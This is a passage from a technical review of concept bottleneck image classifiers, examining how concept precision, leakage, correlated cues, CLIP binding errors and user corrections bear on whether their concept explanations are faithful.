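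Other work supports this. In *Semi-Supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) labelled only 10% of the training data and came close to the best fully supervised model. On average over four datasets, concept accuracy was 2.44% lower and task accuracy 3.93% lower. *VLG-CBM* reports that labels from object detectors made concepts more faithful to the image and also improved classification. Debole and colleagues found a counterexample when they tested that design on CUB. Its concepts were much better than the label-free CBM's, but its F1 was lower, at 0.60 against 0.68.

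Panousis and Marcos see a trade-off between accuracy and concept precision. They call a model flexible if it can improve its accuracy by using concepts that are informative about the class but false of the image, and their most accurate CUB model was among the least precise. Their paired results are more mixed. Among six pairs of CUB models with the same encoder and mask, the trained predictor was more accurate in three. On SUN, the VLM-based model was more accurate in all six pairs, by 3 to 6 points, though it usually had more active concepts.

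Comparing lists of equal length removes that advantage. When both versions kept the 32 highest-scoring concepts on CUB, the trained predictor had a precision of 0.55 and an accuracy of 60.7%, compared with 0.17 and 43.2% for CLIP's scores. The trained predictor scored higher on both measures at every length from 4 to 64.

Choosing which concepts to list involves a trade-off between precision and accuracy. For the trained predictor, the 8 highest-scoring concepts had a precision of 0.75 but gave an accuracy of only 34.1%, and the top 16 had a precision of 0.68 and gave an accuracy of 47.8%. The Bernoulli mask kept about 11 concepts, with a precision of 0.54 and an accuracy of 77.5%. One likely reason for the trade-off is that the attributes a model is surest of are often common ones, such as black eyes, which do little to distinguish species.

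The accuracy a model loses by passing on only the true concepts also depends on whether those concepts determine the class. On Shapes3d they do, because colour and shape determine whether the object is a red pill, and the standard CBM scored 0.99 for both concepts and classes. On CelebA, the 39 attributes don't fully determine the label. Every model's concept scores, taken together, predicted the label better than the true attributes did, so a model that passed on only the true attributes would have classified less accurately.

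CUB has the same problem for some species. Selvaraj and colleagues found that their improved model gave California Gulls and Western Gulls nearly identical concept scores, and it misclassified 27 of the 30 California Gulls in the test set. To help distinguish four easily confused species, they added 128 phrases from the concepts Yang and colleagues had generated, then retrained the classifier. Errors on California Gulls fell to 14, and overall accuracy rose from 81.5% to 82.6%. The new phrases used CLIP's unadjusted scores and had no human labels, so nobody had measured the precision of the concepts that produced this gain.

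## How a model can be accurate while its concepts are wrong

The extra phrases that helped Selvaraj and colleagues tell gulls apart didn't have to be true of the birds, because the class layer receives only numbers and can use any score that differs between species. If the score for "a red head" is usually higher for California Gulls than for Western Gulls, the layer can use that difference, even though neither bird has a red head.

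### Concept names and the class layer

In the usual linear design, the class totals are s = Wc + b, where c is the list of k concept scores, W holds the weights and b the constants. Take any k-by-k matrix M that has an inverse. Replace the scores with c′ = Mc and the weights with W′ = WM⁻¹. Then

W′c′ + b = WM⁻¹Mc + b = Wc + b

Each class's total stays the same for every image, so task accuracy can't change. But each new score can be a blend of the old ones while keeping its original concept name.

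The simplest choice of M swaps two scores. The table does this with two rows from the invented woodpecker example:

| Concept name | Score | Weight, Red-headed Woodpecker | Contribution | Score after swap | Weight after swap | Contribution after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a red head | 2.5 | 0.9 | +2.25 | −0.8 | −0.4 | +0.32 |
| a rosy breast | −0.8 | −0.4 | +0.32 | 2.5 | 0.9 | +2.25 |
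| Sum | | | +2.57 | | | +2.57 |

The Purple Finch's sum also stays at 0.53. The woodpecker's longest bar is now labeled "a rosy breast", and another is labeled "NOT a red head". If a concept counts as active when its score is above zero, precision on these two concepts falls from 1.0 to 0. Blending the two scores, like swapping them, can leave each bird's sum unchanged. If one unit outputs the sum of the two original scores (1.7 for the woodpecker) and the other outputs their difference (3.3), weights of 0.25 and 0.65 again give the woodpecker 2.57.

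Training on class labels alone can't rule this out, because the classification loss depends only on the totals. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that apply logical rules to predicted concepts. A model takes a "reasoning shortcut" when it fits the class labels as well as possible with the wrong concepts. In the paper's digit tasks, one labelled image of each digit is enough to distinguish the right concepts from wrong ones that fit the class labels equally well. Penalising large or numerous weights can discourage blends that need more weights, but it doesn't prevent a swap, because the swapped layer has the same weights in a different order.

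*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) points out that fixing the class layer in advance doesn't always help either. For example, if a fixed layer weights "a red head" and "a rosy breast" equally within each species, a model can swap their scores without changing any species' total.

### CLIP scores as a projection of the image

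In a VLM-based CBM, each score comes from a particular phrase, so a clean swap is unlikely. But the phrases can match the images badly without costing much accuracy. CLIP's score for concept j is the dot product t(j)·x of the phrase's vector and the image's vector, which have 512 numbers each in Selvaraj and colleagues' model. With the phrase vectors stacked as the rows of a matrix T, the scores and class totals are

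c = Tx

s = WTx + b

The whole model is therefore a linear classifier on the image vector x, with weights WT. The phrases only determine which directions of x reach the class layer. With 512 phrases whose vectors are linearly independent, the class layer could recover x exactly and match any linear classifier trained on it. CUB's 312 attributes can't preserve all 512 dimensions, but the model loses little if the vectors for bird photographs vary mostly along a few hundred directions or fewer.

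*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) makes the same argument about the label-free CBM, which has one linear layer for concepts followed by another for classes, and the two amount to a single linear layer. Linear CBMs reached over 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a smaller version of ImageNet, whether their concepts were random strings of characters or terms from Roman law.

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replace the named concepts with random directions in a frozen network's internal values. They calculate concept scores along these directions and train only the class layer. As they added more directions, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. CBMs with named concepts were only slightly more accurate than CBMs with the same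 number of random directions. The results on CUB were similar.

They also prove that random scores can be enough for identical predictions. Suppose that the network's internal values a, a list of d numbers, vary along only m directions. Then a = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and U is a fixed matrix. A random matrix P with K rows produces the scores c = Pa = PUz. If K is at least m, the matrix PU almost certainly has a left inverse, (PU)⁺, and

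a = U(PU)⁺c

If the original network predicts classes from a with weights V, a class layer with weights VU(PU)⁺ gives each class the same total from the random scores as the original network does. If, for example, 512 internal values vary along only 50 directions, 50 random scores are enough to reproduce these totals.

Real internal values probably lie near a curved surface instead of a flat one. For curved surfaces, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a theorem about random projections, by which the number of scores needed to roughly preserve distances between images grows in proportion to the surface's dimension, but only with the logarithm of *d*. Recovering *a* may then take a nonlinear class layer. They acknowledge that the argument fails if the values don't lie near a low-dimensional surface. When they trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the internal values, its error fell steadily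 as they added random scores, which supports the argument.

A separate experiment shows how a trained class layer can make up for bad concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a set of computer-drawn objects with known shapes, colours and textures, and trained CBMs to sort the objects into 36 classes. They then replaced the trained class layer with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes:

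| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, trained class layer | Task accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images like the test images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, images of a different kind | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO (an object detector) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained class layer fits whatever the scores measure, so it is almost perfect in every row. The correct rule works only if the scores measure what their names describe. With Grounding DINO's labels, this rule does barely better than guessing (about 3%), even though concept accuracy is 85%. The detector often failed to find the concepts in these simple drawings, but binary accuracy can stay high when most concepts are absent.

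### Leakage

A concept score can also be roughly right and still leak class information. Debole and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a celebrity's labelled gender and whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman et al., 2021) measured leakage by reducing the bottleneck to a single concept. The paper used each of the ten concepts in turn to predict the severity of arthritis from knee x-rays. A predictor given the concept's true value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, while a jointly trained CBM with the same single concept had an error of only 0.44 to 0.50. The CBM's score for a concept therefore contained more information about severity than the concept's true value did. With all ten concepts, the true values gave the lower error, 0.16 compared with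 0.42 for the joint CBM.

They blamed leakage on joint training, because the classification loss can reshape the concept scores. They expected little leakage from sequential training, which fits the concept scores before the class layer. But their sequential models also had slightly lower errors than the true values did for nine of the ten concepts, and the same error for the tenth.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, confirmed that leakage doesn't require joint training. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the only concepts were "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always absent and their true labels couldn't help with the task. Yet a class layer trained on the soft scores reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

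Although the right answer was always "absent", the scores varied slightly between images. The score for "is 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the main direction in which the images differ, and that position predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. The class layer could therefore use these small variations as a rough description of the image.

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 reduces leakage but doesn't remove it. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by cutting the space of pixel values at random and labelling each image by the side it fell on. With 100 of these concepts, soft scores gave 92.4% accuracy on the odd-or-even task and hard labels gave 78.3%. Knowing which side of one cut an image falls on reveals very little, but knowing this for all 100 cuts narrows down what the image looks like.

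Leakage is stronger when the concept list lacks something the task needs. In another test, the class depended on whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. A model using only the true values of those two concepts can reach 75% accuracy, since the third number decides the class half the time. Jointly trained CBMs exceeded 90% when the penalty for concept errors was small, because the two concept scores also carried information about the missing number.

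Leakage can occur without lowering precision. Suppose a model gives "a red head" a score of 0.91 for one red-headed species and 0.97 for another. The concept is correctly active in both cases, and the class layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. Precision falls when the classification loss pushes scores across the threshold, which is more likely when concept labels have little weight in training.

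Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this by swapping parts between models. They trained five joint CBMs independently, then connected the concept network of each to the class layers of the others. If two models use "red" to mean the same thing, the swap should cost little accuracy. The images showed a single shape, and ten concepts described its form, colour, size and position. The task had five classes, based on form and colour. λ is the weight of concept errors in training:

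| λ | Accuracy, own class layer | Accuracy, another model's class layer | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

With weak concept supervision, each model still classified almost perfectly with its own class layer, but did about as well as guessing with another model's. Concept accuracy was 51.6%, which is also about what chance would give. Each image has 4 of the 10 concepts, so a random list of 4 would match the labels on 52% of decisions on average, with a precision of 0.40.

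Accuracy after swapping varied widely between pairs of models. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez attribute this to each model learning its own permutation of the concepts, with a few pairs matching by luck. This is the name swap from the woodpecker example, arising in ordinary training. Training one concept network with five class layers at once, each with a random fifth of the scores set to zero, raised accuracy after swapping from 26.1% to 48.6% at λ = 0.1, but helped much less at λ = 0.01.

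On CUB with λ = 1, the swap lowered accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%. The five models had therefore learned compatible concept scores, but models can also agree because they all rely on the same wrong cue.

### Correlated cues

A concept score can depend on something that often appears with the named feature. Suppose a unit named "webbed feet" responds to open water, and the feet are visible in only 30 of every 100 photographs with water. The unit's precision is 0.30 if hidden feet count as absent. But water is a useful clue that the bird is a duck or a gull, so the class layer can give the unit a large weight.

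The species itself is a stronger cue, as in the lookup described earlier. A network that recognises a Red-headed Woodpecker from its wings may activate "a red head" even for a young bird whose head is still brown. Such errors hardly affect task accuracy, because the concepts typical of a species point to that species.

Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score, to look for this problem. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird, and for "leg color" they missed the leg. This happened with both joint and independent training, on images where the models had predicted the concepts correctly. Margeloiu and colleagues warn that saliency methods may not suit CBMs, so the maps are only weak evidence.

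Correlated cues can also enter through the labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a vision-language model that labels a picture "boat" whenever it detects water. Random mistakes do much less harm. When they flipped 25% of the true labels in Elements at random, the trained concept scores were still 98% accurate. They show that a linear concept layer can learn the right scores from imperfect labels if, for every concept and every internal value f(j) of the network,

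average of (given label − true label) × f(j) = 0

Random mistakes approximately satisfy this because they are unrelated to the image, but the boat mistakes don't, because they occur where the values that respond to water are high.

Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking imperfect sources of labels by the correlation between label errors and internal values. On Elements, Grounding DINO ranks ahead of CLIP because its average correlation is lower (0.142 against 0.152). Yet Grounding DINO's labels led to the worst accuracy under the correct rule, so such small differences in correlation don't seem to be a good way to rank sources.

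### Binding errors

Many bird attributes combine a property with a part, such as "yellow belly". A model has to detect yellow and link it to the belly, a step researchers call binding. Selvaraj and colleagues found that CLIP tends to assign a bird's main colour to its other parts. A mostly yellow bird with black wings may therefore get a high score for "yellow wings".

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes earlier research suggesting that CLIP matches images and text as unordered collections of concepts. If so, "a red head and black wings" would match a bird with a black head and red wings about as well as a bird that fits the description.

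*Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP on the colours of objects and backgrounds. CLIP usually named an object's colour correctly, but if the object was black, white or grey and the background was coloured, it named the background's colour instead. It made the reverse mistake when asked about a black, white or grey background behind a coloured object, and was right only 5% of the time. The same bias would be a problem on CUB, where many birds have a bright colour on one part and black, white or grey on the others.

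These errors can sharply reduce precision while the class layer still predicts the right class. Suppose a concept list has a "yellow" option for ten body parts, and a bird is yellow on four of them. If CLIP's scores make all ten active, precision on these ten concepts is 0.40. The class layer can still learn that this pattern means a mostly yellow species. These ten scores no longer separate species that differ only in where they are yellow, but other scores may help.

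The missing information may still be in the image vector. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors can often recover which properties belong to which object, even though matching images with text fails to do this. This could help explain why, using the same image encoder, Panousis and Marcos got much higher precision from a predictor trained on human labels than from CLIP's text matching.

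### How much accuracy CUB's attributes can support

If a CBM used only its named attributes, its accuracy would depend on how well those attributes identify the species. Saralajew and colleagues estimated that accuracy by training classifiers on the true image-level labels for the 112 concepts, without the photographs. The best of three types of classifier identified 37.5% of the birds in the test set, while widely used CBMs identify more than 70%.

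They call 37.5% the centre of a "reference band" rather than a strict ceiling, because a CBM could exceed it by using real evidence about its concepts. Only one crowd worker labelled each image, so better labels might identify more birds. A photograph can also show differences of degree that a yes-or-no label leaves out, such as whether a belly is slightly or strongly red. The figure may be low for another reason, which is that the classifiers had only about 24 training images per species, not many for learning from 112 noisy labels.

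The result is different with class-level labels, which give every bird of a species the same list of concepts. The class layers that Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained on CUB identified 99.5% of birds when given the true concept labels. Such a high figure is plausible only because birds of the same species share a list. So when their models kept their accuracy after a swap, this may mean only that the models had all learned similar lists for each species.

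Saralajew and colleagues next tested whether predictions depended on the displayed scores. They froze each model and trained a new linear classifier on its concept scores. With image-level labels, a joint CBM had 58.2% task accuracy. The new classifier reached 57.2% using the model's soft scores and 52.1% using scores rounded to 0 or 1. The scores therefore contained most of the class information, and rounding removed only part of it.

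They also tested a concept embedding model (CEM), a variant that represents each concept with a vector as well as a displayed score. The CEM's task accuracy was 67.5%, but the new classifier reached only 52.2% using the CEM's displayed scores. The rest of the CEM's accuracy depended on information in the vectors that a user wouldn't see.

With class-level labels, rounding the joint CBM's soft scores barely changed its accuracy (69.0% before and 68.5% after), so small variations in those scores can't explain most of that accuracy.

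### Restricting the model to local patches

To find out where the class information in the scores comes from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph could affect a concept score. They used BagNet, a network whose features each depend on one small square of the image. A concept's score was its best match with any square. They trained the concept scores on class-level labels, froze them, and measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from them:

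| Area behind each feature | Concept training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | Concept labels only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concept labels only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Concept labels only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Concept labels only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concept and class labels | 70.6% | 55.0% |

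The images were 224 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel square might cover a bird's eye and part of its face. Restricting the model to these squares cut species accuracy from 72% to 43%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the class information in the unrestricted scores came from outside a local patch.

Some of that information may have been legitimate evidence, since shape, wing pattern and other concepts can span more than one small square. They acknowledge that changing the network can also affect more than the size of the area. They note that 43% is close to the 37.5% reference, but the two figures use different labels. When they trained the same local model on image-level labels, species accuracy was only 25%.

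In the last row, joint training added the classification loss, which raised species accuracy by 12 points and lowered concept accuracy by 20, to 70.6%. That is probably worse than predicting every concept absent, since a typical class-level list marks only about a fifth of the 112 concepts as present.

Saralajew and colleagues found that the size of the concept scores also carries class information. In a standard CBM, a concept score is a dot product, so it depends on the lengths of the image and concept vectors as well as the angle between them. Images with longer vectors tended to have more concepts with extreme scores. When the researchers fixed both lengths, concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but task accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.

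### Heads as proxies for other parts

The local model also makes it possible to trace each score to the square that produced it. Saralajew and colleagues compared the location of that square with the position of the named part, which CUB records. They counted a match when the distance was within 15% of the size of the image. The table shows the share of matches:

| Part named by the concept | Class-level training | Image-level training |
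|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When trained on class-level labels, the model often based its scores for the body, wings and tail on the head, which is one of the best clues to the species. This is the same lookup shortcut, and training on image-level labels weakened it. The low figures for tails and legs may partly reflect how small these parts are. The test included only concepts that the model had correctly predicted as present, so all of these predictions would count as correct in a precision calculation.

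Saralajew and colleagues then blurred the part that each concept names. If the score for "yellow belly" depends on the belly, blurring the belly should lower it more than blurring a random area does. CEM's scores, which range from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 on average, 0.017 more than when a random area was blurred. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the displayed scores did little to explain these changes. Jeon and colleagues had similarly found that scores in label-free CBMs kept 87–90% of their value after the concept's region was deleted.

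The local model responded more strongly, but mainly to the head. Blurring the named part lowered the score, which ranges from −1 to 1, by an average of 0.755 for head concepts and 0.135 for concepts about other parts. Restricting each score to a small patch therefore didn't ensure that it came from the correct patch.

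## What low precision shows about faithfulness

A model that scores "yellow belly" from a bird's head can still be right about the belly. Its explanation is then true of the bird but misleading about how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. A CBM's explanation can go wrong in several places, so it helps to ask three separate questions about a concept such as "a red head":

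1. **Truth:** is the bird's head red?
2. **Grounding:** would the score change if the head were a different colour?
3. **Use:** would the species totals change if the score did?

Precision measures only whether the concepts a model reports are true of the image. Faithfulness depends on whether those concepts are grounded in the image and whether the model uses them in its prediction. A user who reads "a red head" under a photograph will probably assume that the concept is true, grounded and used.

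### Four imagined bird classifiers

Suppose that four models identify birds equally well and display the same kind of concept list. They differ in how they produce the list and what they do with it:

| Model | Precision | Scores respond to the named features | Prediction depends on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing error | low | yes, with mistakes | yes |
| Shuffled names | low | no | yes |
| Species lookup | high | no | yes, but the model identified the species first |
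| Hidden channel | high | yes | no |

The wing-error model often predicts "red wing" for brown wings in evening light. The score comes from the wing's colour, and it raises the totals of species with red wings. "Red wing" is therefore wrong about the bird but faithful to the model, and it would help a developer find the fault. Wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones, and comparing an explanation with human labels tests whether the model did what people think it should have done. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against using human labels to test faithfulness.

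The shuffled model is a good CBM with its concept names mixed up. On CUB's full list, precision would fall to about 0.10, the chance level. Every score, weight and contribution in the explanation is still correct, but the names attached to them are wrong. Restoring the original names would repair the model without retraining.

Neural module networks have a similar problem. They answer a question by assembling small networks, each named for the step it is meant to perform. The assembled plan describes the computation exactly, but *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020) found that ordinary training doesn't make the modules faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trace the problem to a mismatch between what a module does and what people expect from its name. They want explanations both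 to describe the computation correctly and to work the way a reader would assume.

The lookup model recognises the species and reports its typical attributes, most of which are visible in most photographs. The earlier rough estimate of its precision on CUB was 0.71 against the labels for individual photographs. Its final layer uses the concept scores, so the bars accurately show the last step. But the model had identified the bird before it produced any concept scores, and covering the legs wouldn't change its score for "black legs".

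Jacovi and Goldberg describe the same fault in text classifiers that have two parts, a selector that picks out some words and a predictor that sees only those words. In their invented example, a film review mentions Iran and says the writer was disappointed by the film's length. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but it passes "disappointed" to the predictor instead, because people who highlight words for training would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. The predictor does use "disappointed" to label the review negative, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the result.

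The hidden-channel model scores its concepts correctly from the right parts of the bird, then predicts the species from other internal values. Its list of concepts describes the bird well but doesn't explain the prediction. The concept embedding model that Saralajew and colleagues tested partly does this. With class-level labels, its accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 69.7% from its displayed scores alone. Most of its accuracy could have come through the displayed scores, so calling it "unfaithful" would be too blunt. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which can vary between models and between inputs.

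Low precision therefore doesn't distinguish the wing-error model, whose explanations are faithful, from the shuffled model, whose explanations mislead anyone who reads the concept names. High precision doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, since the lookup and hidden-channel models both have it. People would probably trust those two models most. In the study by Panousis and Marcos, trust rose with precision, but participants saw only the concept lists and couldn't have known how the models used them.

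An explanation can help people judge predictions and still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions by learning to reject answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system chose its answers.

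### The argument from low precision

Panousis and Marcos nevertheless treat low precision as "a measurable proxy for leakage-like behavior". Their reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. The model classifies accurately.
2. Most of the concepts it reports are false of the image.
3. A model that reasoned from the concepts as named couldn't be that accurate if most of them were false.
4. So the scores carry information other than what their names express.

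Their most accurate CUB model, with 83.2% accuracy and about 8 of its 51 active concepts right, seems to fit.

Low precision shows that the concept names misdescribe the scores, as they do in the shuffled model. This is a narrower conclusion than "the explanation is unfaithful", because it doesn't imply that the prediction bypasses the scores, which can't happen in a linear CBM.

High accuracy helps separate the shuffled model from the wing-error model. If a model confused brown and red wings at random, the errors would make its species predictions worse. If it predicts "red wing" for every brown wing, the class layer can learn to treat the score as evidence of a red or brown wing, and accuracy need not fall. A mistake this consistent is nearly the same as a concept with the wrong name. The more accurate a model is despite its false concepts, the more likely its concept errors are systematic.

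The first premise is easy to check. The other two depend on the labels, the threshold, the meaning of the names and the difficulty of the task.

### Whether the concepts are really false

Some concepts counted as false may be true but unlabelled. Suppose that CUB's workers missed half of the attributes present in every photograph, so that a typical bird has 60 of the 312 attributes instead of the 30 they labelled. If they were equally likely to miss any attribute, the true precision of the 83.2% model would be about 0.31, twice the measured figure, but most of its concepts would still be false. Chance precision would also double, from 0.10 to 0.19, so the model would be no better relative to guessing.

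Missing labels could explain more of a model's false positives if the model tends to detect the attributes that workers overlook. But CUB's attribute groups limit this effect, because if a worker marked a wing as brown, a model that predicts a blue wing has probably not found an overlooked attribute.

The threshold is a more serious problem for the argument. Suppose a model's scores are perfectly calibrated probabilities, so concepts with a score of 0.15 are present 15% of the time. For one photograph, it gives 50 concepts a score of 0.15 each and all the others almost zero. With a threshold of 0.05, all 50 count as active, but only about 7 or 8 are present, so precision is about 0.15. Yet each score is still the correct probability that the named concept is present. The class layer can also get real information from these scores, because many weak clues can add up to strong evidence for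 a species. The second premise is true here only because the threshold counts concepts as present when the model scored them as probably absent.

AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it helps show whether the threshold caused the low precision. With the larger encoder, the CLIP scores that Panousis and Marcos used had an average AUC of 0.565 on CUB and 0.734 on SUN, where guessing gives 0.5. The CUB scores contain very little information about the named attributes, so a better threshold wouldn't help much. The SUN scores contain a fair amount, and much of the low precision there came from listing too many attributes. The argument is therefore much stronger for their bird models than for their scene models.

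A model may also apply a name more broadly than the annotators did. If "red wing" is active for every reddish-brown wing, it will often be false according to the labels, but a user who knew this could still make sense of the explanation. If broad use explains the errors, the false concepts should be close to the true ones, so a rufous wing might be called "red" but not "blue". Broad use can't explain all the errors, because even when Jeon and colleagues told GPT-4o to accept partial matches, it rejected more than half of the top concepts from the label-free CBM on CUB. Where it does explain them, the conclusion is still literally true, since the score means something slightly different from its name, but the difference hardly matters.

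### Whether a few true concepts are enough

The third premise is false for easy tasks. In the red-pill task on Shapes3d, only two of the 42 concepts matter. A model could output those two correctly along with eight false ones that have zero weight. Its precision would be 0.20 and its accuracy 100%, and its predictions would be based only on the two correct concepts, used as named. Ranking the concepts by contribution would show this, because the false ones would contribute nothing.

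It is hard to see how eight true attributes and 43 false ones could reach 83.2% accuracy on CUB unless the false ones carried useful information about the species. Even all 112 human labels supported only about 37.5% accuracy in Saralajew and colleagues' test. Eight yes-or-no attributes could in theory distinguish CUB's 200 species, since they have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, but each attribute would have to split the species almost evenly, independently of the others, and be the same for every bird of a species. CUB's attributes are far from meeting these conditions.

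The argument works well for VLM-based CBMs on CUB, where the concepts are close to random, the classes are hard to tell apart and the accuracy is high. Those conditions need to be checked before applying it to other models with low concept precision.

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, offer some direct evidence that inaccurate concepts leak more. They trained a CBM to sort news articles into categories from a photograph and an abstract, and measured leakage separately for each concept:

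leakage(i) = max(0, (I(ĉ(i); y) − I(c(i); y)) / H(y))

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the category. The formula compares how much knowing the model's score ĉ(i) reduces uncertainty about the category with how much knowing the concept's label c(i) does. The concepts the model predicted worst had significantly more leakage than the rest.

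This fits the argument, but it doesn't show that inaccuracy causes leakage. The model was trained jointly, so the classification loss could have distorted a concept's score, making it both less accurate and more informative about the category. The labels came from CLIP and a text model, so an "inaccurate" concept is one whose scores don't match those models' labels. Debole and colleagues compared whole designs rather than single concepts and found no consistent link between leakage and the other measures of concept quality.

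Moreau and colleagues go further and make accurate concepts a condition of faithfulness, although they adopt Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, under which the wing-error model is faithful. It seems better to treat concept accuracy and faithfulness separately, because a developer needs to know whether to improve the concept detector or stop trusting the explanation.

### Whether leakage can be harmless

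*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage, treated above as a fault, is necessary. Concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts loses accuracy. For example, a classifier with no concept for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles. If few people will accept a large loss of accuracy for interpretability, a practical CBM needs information beyond its listed concepts.

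Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Split the model's internal representation into a part for each named concept and a remainder R, and let X be the image, Y the class and C the true concepts. The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The remainder holds all the information about the class that is in the image but not in the true concepts. The second condition, localisation, is that each concept's part adds as much information about the class as the true concept would, so that the information about a red head stays in the unit for "a red head". To encourage both conditions, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for class errors the model makes when all its concept scores are replaced with the true values.

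The main test used only 22 of CUB's concepts. One model was an independently trained CBM with little leakage. The other was a hybrid CBM, which had 500 extra units without names or concept labels, and trained with the new penalty:

| Model | Task accuracy | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM, 22 concepts | 47.6% | 0.939 |
| Hybrid CBM, 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units | 73.3% | 0.937 |

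The hybrid model gained nearly 26 points of accuracy with almost no loss in concept quality. It also improved when simulated users corrected its concepts. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five units were the same, compared with 4.5 for two CBMs trained from different random starting points. Without the new penalty, the hybrid model's average was only 2.0.

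These figures show that the hybrid model gives the named concepts sensible weights, but they don't show that those concepts explain its predictions. Five hundred small weights can contribute more than five large ones, and the extra 26 points must depend on information that the 22 concepts don't supply. The AUC is also based on class-level labels, which a model can match by recognising the species. In terms of the four imagined classifiers, the hybrid model has a hidden channel alongside a working visible one, and concept precision would be the same however much the hidden channel contributed.

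Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that with an incomplete concept list even a CBM without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. The first point is fair, but the second seems to confuse explaining a prediction with getting it right. If a CBM uses 22 concept scores and nothing else, those scores fully explain its prediction, even when the prediction is wrong because the task requires a 23rd concept.

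The other reply is that users read the concept names. Someone who sees "a red head: +2.25" takes it as a claim about the head and how much it mattered. If the score also contains information about the wings, the reader has no way to know, and the claim is misleading however accurate the model is. Saralajew and colleagues point out that this affects corrections too. A class layer learns what the "curved beak" score means from the model's own scores. If that score tracks the species, the class layer will use it as information about the species even after a person has corrected it by looking at the beak.

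This objection is strongest when the extra information is mixed into the named scores. When it is in separate units, as in the hybrid model, the display could include another bar labelled "features without names" to show users how much of the prediction the concepts leave unexplained. Similarly, Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage may be benign on CUB, but want researchers to find out where the additional accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

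Corrections can still cause errors when the information is kept separate. Suppose a model grades arthritis from 0 to 3, and a bone spur should add one grade. The model misses spurs in blurry x-rays, and an unnamed unit has learned to add the missing grade in those cases. For a patient whose true grade is 2, the other concepts contribute 1, the spur score contributes 0 and the unnamed unit contributes 1, so the model correctly predicts 2. If a radiologist then corrects the spur score, the total rises to 3, which is wrong because the unnamed unit had already made up for the missed spur.

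Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that true corrections can do any amount of damage even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author, had already noted that these two conditions don't determine how the class layer uses the scores.

They then trained hybrid CBMs on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts and simulated users who corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the prediction error slightly on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the error was at some point higher than with no corrections. A second penalty, for any single correction that increases the error, cut this to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%. Harm was also more common when the concept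 list left out more of what the task required, which is when benign leakage is supposed to help.

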